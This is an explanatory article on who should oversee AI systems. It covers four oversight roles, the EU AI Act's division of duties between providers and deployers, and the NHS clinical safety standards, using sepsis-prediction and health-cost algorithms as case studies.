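# Who should oversee AI systems: architects, builders, technicians and operators

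## The four roles and what each needs to know

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means that people watch an AI system at work and step in when it goes wrong. Hospitals, banks, employers and public agencies use AI systems to help decide who gets treatment, credit, a job interview or a benefit, and lawmakers rely on oversight to address the risks that technical safeguards don't remove. The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, requires it for high-risk systems. It is less clear who should do the overseeing. A doctor who acts on a system's output may not know how the model learned to produce it, and the engineer who trained the model may never have been on a hospital ward.

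### Four roles, sorted by decision

The people around an AI system are easiest to tell apart by what they decide. The *architect* decides what the system is for, what counts as success and which errors are tolerable. The *builder* turns that purpose into data, a trained model and software, and so decides which records the model learns from and what it learns to predict. Once the system is in service, the *technician* monitors, updates and repairs it, and decides when a change in its behaviour is serious enough to act on. The *operator* uses it in daily work and decides, case by case, whether to act on its output. (The "software architect" of a job advert, who plans how the parts of a program fit together, is a builder in this sense.)

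These four names are a working vocabulary, and laws, standards and handbooks use other sets. *The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance* (Kuehnert, Kim and colleagues, 2025) uses six groups from a risk framework by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology: leaders, designers, developers, deployers, end users and impacted communities. GSA's *AI Guide for Government*, a handbook for US federal agencies, has a project sponsor who makes the go/no-go decisions, a practitioner from the programme office who knows the daily work, and data scientists and data engineers who build the system. In O'Reilly's *People of MLOps*, a chapter on how companies run machine-learning models, subject matter experts set the goals and keep checking that the model meets the original need. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, separates makers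 of general-purpose models from makers of specialised systems and adds infrastructure providers, governance bodies and people indirectly affected by AI decisions.

Neither the GSA list nor the survey's includes the person who keeps a system working after launch, which is one reason to name the technician as a role. The available tools also serve some roles better than others. Kuehnert and colleagues sorted 226 published tools for responsible AI by the people and stages of work they serve, and found that most were for designers and developers handling data, modelling and testing. Few help leaders decide whether a system is worth building, and few are for end users. Only 36.3% of the tools came with any evidence that their makers had checked whether they were usable or effective. The count covers published, English-language tools that name a role or a stage, so it is a better guide to the literature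 than to what firms do in private.

### An invented example: the sepsis alarm

Suppose a hospital wants earlier warning of sepsis, the body's life-threatening reaction to an infection. It installs an alarm that reads patients' records and estimates each patient's risk. The head of emergency medicine sets the alarm's purpose. Data scientists at a software company train the model on old patient records. Two people in the hospital's IT department maintain it, and a nurse answers it at the bedside. Each of them can answer a question that the others cannot:

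- Head of emergency medicine (architect): how many false alarms are worth putting up with to catch one more case?
- Data scientists (builder): which patients did the model learn from, and what made a patient in those records count as septic?
- IT staff (technician): has anything in the data feed changed since last month?
- Nurse (operator): does the patient in this bed, right now, look ill in a way that fits the alarm?

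Engineering alone cannot settle the architect's question of how sensitive to make the alarm. In *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care*, Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues (2020) counted 39,918 adults who came to the emergency department of Duke University Hospital in North Carolina between March and August 2018; 6.5% of them had sepsis at some point in their stay. At that rate, 65 of every 1,000 patients would have sepsis. A hypothetical sensitive setting that catches 80% of the septic patients and wrongly flags 10% of the rest would give 52 true alarms, about 94 false ones and 13 missed patients. A stricter hypothetical setting that catches 60% and wrongly flags 3% would give 39 true alarms, 28 false ones and 26 missed patients. The stricter setting raises the share of alarms that are right, known as positive predictive value, from 36% to 58%,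 but doubles the number of missed patients. Which setting is better depends on how much harm a missed case does and how soon tired staff start to ignore an alarm that is usually wrong.

The builder's question is harder than it looks because doctors have no gold standard for diagnosing sepsis. *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* lists this among the reasons so many patients don't get proper treatment. Whether a patient is labeled "septic" in the training records therefore depends on the rule someone chose. Under another rule, the same patients would be labeled differently, which would change the model's accuracy.

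Duke has a real alarm of this kind, Sepsis Watch, and Sendak and colleagues, who belong to the team behind it, describe who made which decisions. Frontline clinicians proposed the project in October 2015, after earlier alerts at the hospital had worn staff out without improving patients' outcomes. Clinicians chose the thresholds and time windows that define sepsis, in line with a measure the US Medicare and Medicaid agency uses to check hospitals' sepsis treatment. Clinical leaders prioritized positive predictive value and, in exchange, accepted a model that is harder to interpret. Those are architect's decisions, and doctors made them before the team wrote any code. Data scientists and statisticians then built the model, without training it for intensive care, and the system went live on 5 November 2018.

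Duke also split the operator's job between specialist nurses and emergency physicians. The nurses, who belong to the hospital's rapid response team, sort the alarms and call the physician, who must confirm each case before the patient goes on the treatment list. On the technician's side, the system was up 99.34% of the time during a six-month pilot, with four interruptions. In one of them the data stopped updating, which a nurse could easily mistake for a quiet shift.

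### One person, several roles; one role, several companies

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, a framework for human oversight that is partly a response to the AI Act, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) insist that the figures in their model are roles, not individuals. They describe a radiologist who works with a diagnostic tool, spots a wrong output, overrides it and reports the pattern to the people who can retrain the model. She uses and oversees the tool within the same few minutes. At the extreme, a doctor who writes a small program to sort her own referrals, fixes it when it breaks and acts on its results holds all four roles. She loses no information between roles, but she also has no colleague in a position to catch what she misses.

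A single role can also be split between different groups. Several definitions in the AI Act, listed on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, allow for this. A "provider", the body that puts a system on the market or into service under its own name, may develop the system itself or have another firm develop it. A "downstream provider" integrates a model into its system, and that model may come from a different company. So the software company behind the sepsis alarm could have adapted a general-purpose model from a large AI developer. In that case, perhaps nobody at the company knows everything the model was trained on. Sendak and colleagues warn of a smaller version of this problem inside health systems, where one group of engineers is responsible for the incoming data and another for the model that uses it.

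More than one party can also shape a system's purpose. The Act defines "intended purpose" as the use that the provider specifies in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. But a hospital that buys the alarm and chooses its threshold decides which errors are tolerable, and to that extent it is an architect too. Under *Recital 83*, a body that acts in more than one role takes on the duties of each.

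### Other meanings of "operator"

The AI Act uses "operator" in a much wider sense than the four roles do. The European Commission page lists six kinds: provider, product manufacturer, deployer, authorised representative, importer and distributor. (A deployer is a body that uses an AI system under its authority in a professional activity.) *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025) explains that this umbrella term lets legislators write common rules for all six and still give each its own duties. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text from the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows that the July 2026 amendments did not change the term.

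The list does not include the person at the screen. *Actors*, an overview by the Austrian regulator RTR, notes that "users" and "affected persons" are not actors within the meaning of the Act. So when the nurse answers the sepsis alarm, the legal operator is the hospital, as deployer. A self-employed doctor who uses such software in her own practice would seem to be both the legal operator and the person at the screen.

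Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, uses "operator" in yet another sense. *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, defines operators as the companies and individuals that access Claude through its programming interface, typically to build products and services. They often do not follow the resulting conversations in real time. The person who types is the "user", and a developer who builds an app and also uses it is both. A copy of Claude can also be the operator for other copies when it gives them tasks. In the four-role scheme, most of Anthropic's operators would be architects and builders.

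The closest match for the nurse is "AI user", which a technical report by the standards bodies ISO and IEC uses for any individual or group that interacts with a system. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026) adopts this term in a scheme that combines legal and technical vocabulary.

### What counts as oversight

Gaube and colleagues define human oversight as a deliberate activity meant to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or the law requires it. Oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely and less severe.

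Oversight is deliberate only if an organisation assigns it to particular people, trains them and fits the job into its structure. A nurse who happens to notice something odd about an alarm and does nothing is not overseeing it. To monitor a system, an overseer has to receive the right information, notice it and interpret it correctly. To intervene, she needs authority, skill and an available action that would address the risk. If the sepsis alarm has stopped receiving laboratory results and its screen gives no sign of this, the nurse lacks the information she needs to monitor it, however skilled she is. If she knows about the fault but may neither silence the alarm nor report it to anyone who can, she can monitor but not intervene. The framework also distinguishes correcting single outputs in real time from slower systemic and compliance layers of oversight.

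Using a system is different from overseeing it, even when one person does both. The nurse is using the system when she starts a sepsis work-up because the alarm went off. She oversees it if she dismisses the alarm as wrong and reports it to the IT department, under a procedure that makes this part of her job.

Accountability is the obligation to explain and answer for what happened, and it can fall on a hospital director who has never seen the alarm. Legal liability falls on whoever a court or regulator can make pay, which may be the manufacturer. Neither has to fall on the person watching the system, and the AI Act places further duties on providers and deployers. Confusing these obligations does damage. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can give people responsibility without the power to prevent harm, and that blame for a failure can shift from designers and organisations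 to an individual overseer, who becomes the scapegoat.

### Domain, system and local knowledge

People in any of the four roles can be responsible for overseeing an AI system, and so can an outsider. In practice, according to *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), overseers are usually either domain experts, who can judge whether an output is accurate, or oversight experts trained in how AI fails. Domain expertise means knowing the work the system serves, such as medicine, lending or law. System expertise means knowing how the system was developed, how it behaves and how it fails.

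The third kind is local knowledge, which covers what the other two do not: the patients, routines, software and habits of one particular site. For example, the night shift on this ward enters its vital signs in one batch at six in the morning, so the alarm works with incomplete data until then. Neither a sepsis specialist from another city nor the data scientists could know that.

A system that tested well can still fail if its designers don't know how its users work. *Write on Paper, Wrong in Practice* (2025) describes a pilot in which language models turned clinicians' rough notes into formal ones. Many of the technical problems that participants raised came from design assumptions that did not fit how they worked. One model, trained on past pairs of rough and finished notes, had picked up an assumption about what a good rough note looks like. Habits and clinical roles varied so much within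 the organisation that a single system was unlikely to suit everyone.

Builders seem to miss this context even when the task calls for it. *Policy alone is probably not the solution* (2025) tested how developers explain a medical AI tool to patients and nurses, and 66% of participants did not relate their explanation to the larger workflow around the tool. Few of the explanations for patients covered what the result meant for the patient or what to do next.

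There is less evidence about technicians. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (2025), a survey of research on monitoring machine-learning systems, found that the explicit use of context during monitoring is largely unexplored. This gap suggests that technicians have few methods to use when a number on a dashboard changes for reasons outside the software, though it is weak evidence of how good any particular technician is.

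The entries below are judgements about the usual case. The studies above are relevant to some of them, and the rest are based on each role's daily work.

| Role | Domain expertise | System expertise | Local knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architect | Strong if a practitioner holds the role, weak if a manager or vendor does | Usually weak | Knows the organisation's aims; often weak on daily routine |
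| Builder | Usually weak, and second-hand from advisers | Strong | Usually weak, above all for a product sold to many sites |
| Technician | Usually weak | Strong on current behaviour; often weak on the reasons for the design | Knows the data feeds; often weak on what staff do with the output |
| Operator | Strong | Usually weak | Strong |

Few people could have all the knowledge that a single role requires. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) covers studies that tested AI explanations on 116 groups of participants, and only 9 of those groups knew both the medical domain and machine learning. The true share may well be higher, because researchers did not record most groups' knowledge of machine learning. The figure also reflects whom they recruited, not who works in hospitals. Still, it gives little support to a plan that relies on finding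 one person who knows everything.

Suppose the hospital's laboratory renames its lactate test, a blood test that doctors use when they suspect sepsis, and the alarm stops receiving the result. The technician sees a column of missing values but doesn't know how much they matter. The data scientists know that the model relies heavily on lactate, but they work for another company and nobody has told them about the new name. The nurse is glad to hear fewer alarms. The head of emergency medicine reads in a monthly report that false alarms have fallen and takes this as good news. The technician and the data scientists could probably find the fault in one telephone call, but neither has a reason to call the other.

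## How law, standards and contracts divide the duties

In the lactate example, neither the hospital's technician nor the software company's data scientists had a reason to call the other. The law can create one. The AI Act divides oversight between the provider (the software company) and the deployer (the hospital), and requires each to give the other certain information.

Most of these duties apply only to high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because it is a product, such as a medical device, covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I of the Act, or because it helps keep such a product safe. It can also be high-risk because it is used in one of the eight areas listed in Annex III, which include education and the administration of justice. The European Commission has confirmed that human involvement, such as leaving the final decision to a person, does not change the classification,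 according to *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026), a post on the legal blog Data Protection Report.

### The provider designs, the deployer staffs

Article 14 binds the provider, which must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. In Osborne Clarke's text of the Act, the provider can build oversight measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to implement, or do both. The people who oversee the system must then be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do five things:

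- understand what it can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output, or not use the system at all
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state.

The provider has to make these things possible, but overseers may still be unable to detect errors. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, also doubt that the list suits AI agents, systems that pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision. A hospital can switch off a sepsis alarm and go back to its old routine, but an agent may already have done something irreversible by the time someone presses the stop button, and there might be no safe state to return to.

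The provider must also write instructions for use, which under Article 13 cover the system's intended purpose, its accuracy, the circumstances that could lower that accuracy, the maintenance it needs and the oversight measures. "When appropriate", they also specify the input data. The hospital's IT staff would learn from good instructions that the sepsis model needs a lactate result, but they might not learn how heavily the model relies on it, which is what the technician needed to know.

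Article 26 turns to the deployer. On the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the first staffing duty is to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. The hospital must also:

- ensure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative
- monitor the system on the basis of the instructions
- keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months
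- suspend the system, and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities, if it has reason to think that normal use may put health, safety or fundamental rights at risk.

The renamed laboratory test therefore looks like the hospital's responsibility, since the hospital controls the data feed. The monitoring duty gives the technician a way to report the problem to the provider, but she first has to recognise that the empty column matters.

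Some deployers have little evidence so far that they are meeting these duties, according to Sharma's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*. Sharma, who founded a consultancy, assessed about a dozen organisations over a year. Teams would spend weeks debating whether they were a provider or a deployer, and then stop. As evidence of oversight they pointed to an organisation chart. Sharma looks for a named reviewer with the authority to decide, a trigger for stepping in, an escalation route and a record of what happened when the system behaved abnormally. When he asked for the escalation route or the threshold for suspending a system, people often fell silent. He gives no counts, and readiness assessments are his business, so his account is a practitioner's impression and not a survey.

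### Must the deployer implement the provider's measures?

If the instructions for the sepsis alarm require a physician to confirm each case before treatment starts, is the hospital legally bound to arrange that?

Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that deployers are not required to implement the oversight measures that providers must specify. They say that deployers must follow the instructions, but that this general duty does not clearly extend to setting up complex oversight mechanisms. They add that the monitoring duty requires only passive observation, and suspension when risks arise. Their conclusion is more definite than their first point, which leaves some doubt about what the duty to follow instructions covers.

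The text of the Act points the other way, once four provisions are side by side:

- Article 13(3)(d): the instructions for use must contain the human oversight measures referred to in Article 14.
- Article 14(3)(b): those measures include ones that the provider identifies as appropriate for the deployer to implement.
- Article 26(1): deployers must take appropriate technical and organisational measures to ensure that they use the system in accordance with the instructions.
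- Article 26(3): deployers stay free to arrange their staff and work as they see fit "for the purpose of implementing the human oversight measures indicated by the provider".

The closing words of Article 26(3) make little sense if implementation is optional. They seem to let the hospital decide how it implements the measures (which physician, on which shift, with what backup) but not whether it does. Article 27 rests on the same assumption. It requires some deployers, including public bodies, to assess a system's impact on fundamental rights before they first use it, and to describe how they implement the oversight measures "according to the instructions for use". Gardhouse and colleagues do not discuss either phrase in their passage. For the duty to follow instructions, they cite Article 13(1), which concerns the provider's design.

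The cautious version of their claim still partly holds. The Act does not explicitly require deployers to implement every measure the provider specifies. Article 26(1) requires "appropriate" steps, and a deployer could argue that an expensive mechanism isn't appropriate. Much also depends on the provider's instructions. If they require only that a qualified person review the outputs, almost any arrangement will comply.

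Courts have not had to settle this because the duties do not apply yet, and official guidance may come before any ruling. The amended Article 96 requires the Commission to write guidelines on Article 26. *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, from the Cypriot organisation EOC, lists guidelines on the obligations of providers and deployers among the Commission's plans for 2026.

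### What changed in July 2026

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed Articles 13, 14 and 26 without changing their wording. The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 but now start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and on 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. The main reasons lawmakers gave were that the technical standards and the national authorities were behind schedule. A tool that screens job applicants falls under the earlier date. The sepsis alarm probably falls under the later one, if it is a medical device that needs an outside assessment.

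If a system is on the market before the date the high-risk rules start to apply to it, it stays exempt unless its design later changes significantly. Once one unit has been lawfully sold before that date, later units of the same type and model are also exempt, as long as the design stays the same. Systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline of 2 August 2030. A private hospital could therefore buy a sepsis alarm in 2027 and use it for years without Article 14 or Article 26 ever applying to it, though medical-device law still would.

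The provider's duties could also shrink. For Annex I systems, the Commission can now limit the duties in Articles 9 to 15, which include human oversight, where product law already protects people equally well. It has until 2 August 2027 to specify the cases, according to the Official Journal. (*EU AI Act Update* (2026), a summary by the law firm Orrick, gives 2028.) The Commission cannot limit Article 26 in this way.

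The AI literacy duty in Article 4 has applied since February 2025 and covers all AI systems, not only high-risk ones. AI literacy means the skills and knowledge to use AI in an informed way and to recognise its risks. Providers and deployers previously had to take measures to ensure, "to their best extent", that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. They must now take measures to support its development, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. Lawmakers made the change to spare smaller firms a compliance burden. AI Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026), a note from a German learning platform, calls it pragmatic and stresses that the duty remains mandatory. The change is smaller than it first appears, because the old duty already required only best efforts, but it removes the "sufficient level" that a regulator could have tried to enforce.

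The softer Article 4 does not lower the competence that Article 26 requires of people who oversee high-risk systems, but Article 26 won't apply before December 2027. Until then, the Act requires the hospital only to support the nurse's learning about AI. Any requirement that she be competent to oversee the alarm would have to come from another law or the hospital's own rules.

### When a deployer becomes a provider

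A company that only uses AI can take on a provider's duties without writing any code. Under Article 25, this happens if the company puts its own name on a high-risk system already on the market, substantially modifies such a system, or changes the intended purpose of another system so that the system becomes high-risk. Data Protection Report's examples include an organisation that creates an agent to sift CVs. A personnel manager could perhaps do that in an afternoon with a general-purpose assistant. Her employer would then need technical documentation, a quality management system and a conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a system meets the Act's requirements.

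The law is less clear when a deployer finds a new use for a system that is already high-risk. Suppose the hospital starts using sepsis scores to decide who gets an intensive-care bed. The rule on changed purposes covers only systems that were not high-risk before. The hospital may have made a "substantial modification", because the definition includes a change to the purpose for which the provider had the system assessed. But the definition describes a change to the system, and the hospital has not changed the software. The simpler objection is that Article 26(1) requires the hospital to follow the instructions, and it no longer does.

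A new provider takes on the builder's duties but often lacks the builder's knowledge. Article 25(2) therefore requires the original provider to help. Under the July amendments, it must hand over enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing and validation. A breach can now lead to a fine.

The original provider owes none of this, however, if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. A customer who ignores that restriction becomes the provider and has no claim under Article 25(2) to the information a provider needs. Article 25(4) might fill part of the gap, since it requires the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its components, including AI models, to agree in writing on information and access. But a supplier that has ruled out high-risk uses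 may not want to sign such an agreement.

### When a model has no single purpose

Many of the AI Act's rules depend on a system's intended purpose, but a general-purpose model does not have one purpose. Gardhouse and colleagues report that, under the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, a general-purpose system counts as high-risk unless its provider explicitly limits the intended purpose and excludes high-risk uses in all the relevant materials, including the instructions, contracts and terms of service. A disclaimer alone is not enough if those materials show that high-risk uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable.

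Contract wording can therefore affect both whether the original provider has high-risk duties and whether it must help a customer who turns the system to a high-risk use. The draft guidelines set a fairly strict test for the first question. For the second, Article 25(2) requires only that the provider has "clearly specified" its restriction, and it is not yet clear whether regulators will apply the stricter test there too.

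Contracts and usage policies also define what a general-purpose model is to be used for, as a statement of purpose does for the sepsis alarm. Under Anthropic's constitution (2026), Anthropic sets the outer limits. The business customer, which Anthropic calls the operator, sets the task within those limits and can narrow or widen what Claude does for users. The user gives instructions within whatever the customer allows. Business customers must accept Anthropic's usage policies, and by doing so they take responsibility for appropriate use on their platforms.

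Claude is supposed to treat a customer's instructions much as an employee treats those of a reasonably trusted manager, and to follow an unexplained instruction if there is plausibly a legitimate business reason for it. However, a customer cannot override some protections for users. Claude should still tell users what it cannot help with, so that they can look elsewhere, and it should not deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks.

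If the hospital builds a note-taking assistant on Claude, the hospital is the architect of that assistant, and Anthropic has set the boundaries in advance without knowing anything about the ward. The layers help to settle whose instruction prevails when two conflict, but not who checks the notes. Anthropic's usage policy, as revised in September 2025, partly settles that question. For consumer-facing uses in fields such as healthcare, law and finance, it requires a qualified professional to review the advice or decision before it is final. This oversight duty is contractual, so Anthropic can enforce it by cutting off the customer's access, but a patient is not a party to the contract.

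Contracts can also move duties to people who cannot carry them out. Gardhouse and colleagues note that software providers in the US have in some settings shifted risk management onto end users, and they warn that this fails when the people responsible for a risk lack practical control over it.

### Two safety cases for one system

In England, two National Health Service (NHS) standards older than the AI Act require written safety evidence from both the manufacturer of a health IT system (DCB0129) and the organisation that deploys and uses it (DCB0160). Each must keep a hazard log, which lists what could go wrong, how serious it would be and what reduces the risk. Each must also produce a clinical safety case, which is an evidence-based argument that the system is acceptably safe for its use, and name a clinical safety officer, a registered clinician trained in clinical risk management, who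 is responsible for this work.

For the sepsis alarm, the manufacturer's log might list a missing laboratory result as a hazard and describe its effect on the risk score. The hospital would start from that entry and add local knowledge, for example that its laboratory sometimes renames tests and that the night shift enters vital signs late. The hospital's safety officer could also call a named counterpart at the manufacturer. The AI Act does not require such a document from deployers in general. Its closest equivalent is the fundamental-rights assessment, which only some deployers must carry out.

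The pairing has limits because the standards cover health software in general, and a clinical safety officer may know little about how machine-learning models fail. A hazard that both parties miss will not appear in either log.

Both standards were in force in April 2025, when NHS England told suppliers and NHS organisations to comply with them in its guidance on AI scribes, which turn consultations into notes. NHS England has had the standards under review, so the details may change.

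### Which roles the frameworks leave out

Voluntary frameworks divide people up differently. The *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) groups them by task: design, development, deployment, and operation and monitoring, with further groups for testing, domain expertise and governance. It lists end users and affected communities separately.

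The international standard *ISO/IEC 22989* (2022) groups the parties involved with AI systems mostly by their position in the market: AI providers, producers, customers, partners (such as data suppliers and auditors), subjects and relevant authorities. It classes AI users as customers.

Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) divides responsibility within the deploying organisation among key decision-makers, product teams, the cybersecurity team and users. Under the framework, organisations should also settle responsibilities with outside developers and suppliers.

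None of these lists was drawn up with the four roles in mind, so the matches below are approximate.

| Framework | Architect | Builder | Technician | Operator | Missing or blurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act | Provider, which specifies the purpose; partly the deployer | Provider | Split between provider and deployer, which both monitor | The person assigned to oversight | Technician has no name; operator is not a legal actor |
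| NIST | Design; governance | Development | Operation and monitoring | End users; partly operation and monitoring | None missing, but technician and operator overlap |
| ISO/IEC 22989 | Only implied, in provider or customer | AI producer | No separate role | AI user | Technician; architect is unclear |
| Singapore | Key decision-makers | Product teams | Shared by product and cybersecurity teams | Users | Technician as a separate role |
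| Anthropic's constitution | Anthropic for the limits, business customer for the task | Anthropic for the model, business customer for the product | No separate role | User | Technician |

Of the four roles, these schemes most often leave the technician unnamed. One likely reason is that several of them distinguish between organisations, or between the parties to a contract, and a technician can work for either side. Some do cover the technician's work: ISO/IEC 22989 includes operation and monitoring as a stage in a system's life, and the AI Act requires the provider's instructions to describe maintenance and how often it is due. But a hospital that assigned duties from ISO's list of roles could fill every role and still have nobody responsible for the laboratory feed.

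## How the purpose gets lost between those who set it and those who build

Even when every role is assigned to a named person, the architect's purpose may get lost as others turn it into software. The head of emergency medicine wants "earlier warning of sepsis", but a data scientist cannot train a model on that phrase. She needs something recorded for every past patient. Each step from the phrase to the finished alarm involves a medical decision, whether or not a doctor makes it.

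### From a phrase to a threshold

Data scientists call the first part of this work problem formulation, which means turning a loose aim into a variable they can predict from a particular dataset. The team then has to label past cases, decide how to test the model and pick the score at which the alarm sounds. The table shows these steps for the hypothetical sepsis alarm, and its last column is a judgement about the usual case.

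| Step | In the sepsis alarm | Domain judgment it needs | Who usually makes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose in words | Warn staff early enough to help | Which patients do staff now treat too late? | Architect |
| Measurable target | "Meets the sepsis criteria within 12 hours" | Would predicting this change anyone's treatment? | Builder, from what the records hold |
| Training labels | Each past patient marked septic or not | Which tests and drugs count as signs, and whom do the records miss? | Builder writes the rule; experts may label cases |
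| Evaluation | Scores compared with what happened to other patients | Which patients, and up to what moment in their stay? | Builder |
| Release threshold | Alarm sounds above a score of 30 | How many false alarms can this ward absorb? | Vendor's default, or the deployer's project team |

At Duke, clinicians settled the definition of sepsis before anyone wrote code. Research on how builders use experts suggests this is unusual. For *The Deskilling of Domain Expertise in AI Development* (2022), Sambasivan and Veeraraghavan interviewed 68 developers who build AI for low-resource settings. The developers treated domain experts, such as farmers and radiologists, as data collectors doing standard, repeatable tasks, and blamed the experts' work habits when the data was poor. *What Makes An Expert?* (2024), a review of machine-learning research, found that papers often leave "expert" undefined and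 tend to use experts for textbook knowledge, such as when annotating data.

Experts therefore tend to join at the labelling step, after someone else has fixed the target. A radiologist asked to mark scans as "tumour" or "no tumour" has no way to record that she thinks the useful question is how fast the tumour is growing. Neither study measured how often this spoils a product, but several well-documented failures began with a target or a use that an expert could have questioned.

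### Health spending in place of health need

Many US health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so the health systems buy software to choose the patients. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, examined one widely used product. Its stated goal was to predict complex health needs, but its manufacturer trained it to predict each patient's total medical costs in the following year.

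The researchers had the scores and records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. A score above the 97th percentile put a patient forward for the programme automatically, and a score above the 55th prompted the patient's doctor to consider it. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. The researchers simulated a fairer cut-off by swapping healthier White patients above it for sicker Black patients below it until the gap closed. This raised the Black share of patients put forward automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%.

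The software did not use race as an input, and by one common test it was fair. A risk score R is calibrated across two groups for an outcome Y if

E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, White]

People with the same score should have the same average outcome, whichever group they belong to. This roughly held for costs but not for illness. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 a year and White patients $4,995. But Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Likely reasons include trouble getting to a doctor and lower trust in the health system. A model that predicts costs accurately will therefore underrate how ill Black patients are, and testing it against cost data would not reveal the problem.

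Choosing cost made some sense, because the programmes exist partly to save money. The Society of Actuaries also judged the accuracy of the ten most widely used tools by how well they predicted costs. But someone who knew care management could have objected, even on financial grounds, that avoidable costs were closer to the purpose than total costs. Obermeyer and colleagues point out that these programmes mainly prevent the crises that put people in hospital, and that they increase spending on other things, such as primary care.

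To see how much the label mattered, the researchers trained three new models in the same way on different labels and looked at the patients each placed in the top 3%.

| Label | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of active chronic conditions in the top 3% | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
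| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three models predict all three outcomes reasonably well, so a builder who compared only their accuracy might see little reason to prefer one. Yet the share of Black patients in the top group nearly doubles from the first row to the last.

The doctors who had the final say on many patients did little to correct the effects of the poorly chosen label. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Picking patients at random within each band of scores would have given 18.3%, and the researchers' test could not distinguish the difference from chance. Picking the sickest patients in each band would have given 26.9%. Eligibility rules also affected who enrolled, so the doctors were not solely responsible for the result.

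The manufacturer repeated the analysis on almost 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers then worked with the company on a label that combined health and cost. Using this label with the same patients, inputs and training process cut the excess to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. A count of diagnosed conditions is also a proxy, because only people who see a doctor get a diagnosis, but blood pressure readings and laboratory tests showed the same pattern.

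### A sepsis model tested too late in the patient's stay

Epic Systems, a US company that makes electronic health records, released a sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals installed it. Epic reported an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.76 to 0.83. AUROC is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so random guessing would get 0.5.

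In 2021, Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an external validation of a sepsis alarm, which tested it on patients whose data the developer had not used. Across 38,455 hospital stays, the AUROC was 0.63. When set to sound at a score of 6, the alarm went off in 18% of stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis.

Kamran and colleagues (2024) then tested the model using only predictions made before the first sign that a clinician suspected sepsis, such as an order for antibiotics or a blood culture. The AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.47. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside tests with results ranging from that 0.47 to 0.83, so the model did work well in some places.

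One likely reason for the drop is that the model used antibiotics as a predictor. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually already suspects an infection. If the score rises after her order and the patient later meets the formal criteria for sepsis, the test counts the prediction as a success, but the nurse has learned nothing that the doctor didn't know. The architect wanted early warning, but the model could score well in the evaluation by agreeing with the doctor. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) suggests two further reasons: Epic had tested the model against non-clinical labels, and the model did not transfer well between hospitals.

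Epic products other than the sepsis model also disappointed. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled outside tests of five Epic models, including ones for readmission and missed appointments. The models performed worse than Epic had reported, and their performance varied widely.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in November 2022. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, hospitals train it on their own records, with Sepsis-3, a consensus clinical definition, as the outcome. The 2026 study by Wong and colleagues covered 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems. The second version's AUROC was 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version in the same study. Epic had reported 0.83 to 0.86, so this time the outside figures broadly matched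 its own. The new version's AUROC was still 0.80 to 0.90 when the researchers counted only predictions made before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis. Changing the label, the inputs and the training data seems to have fixed much of what was wrong, although the study cannot separate the effects of these changes.

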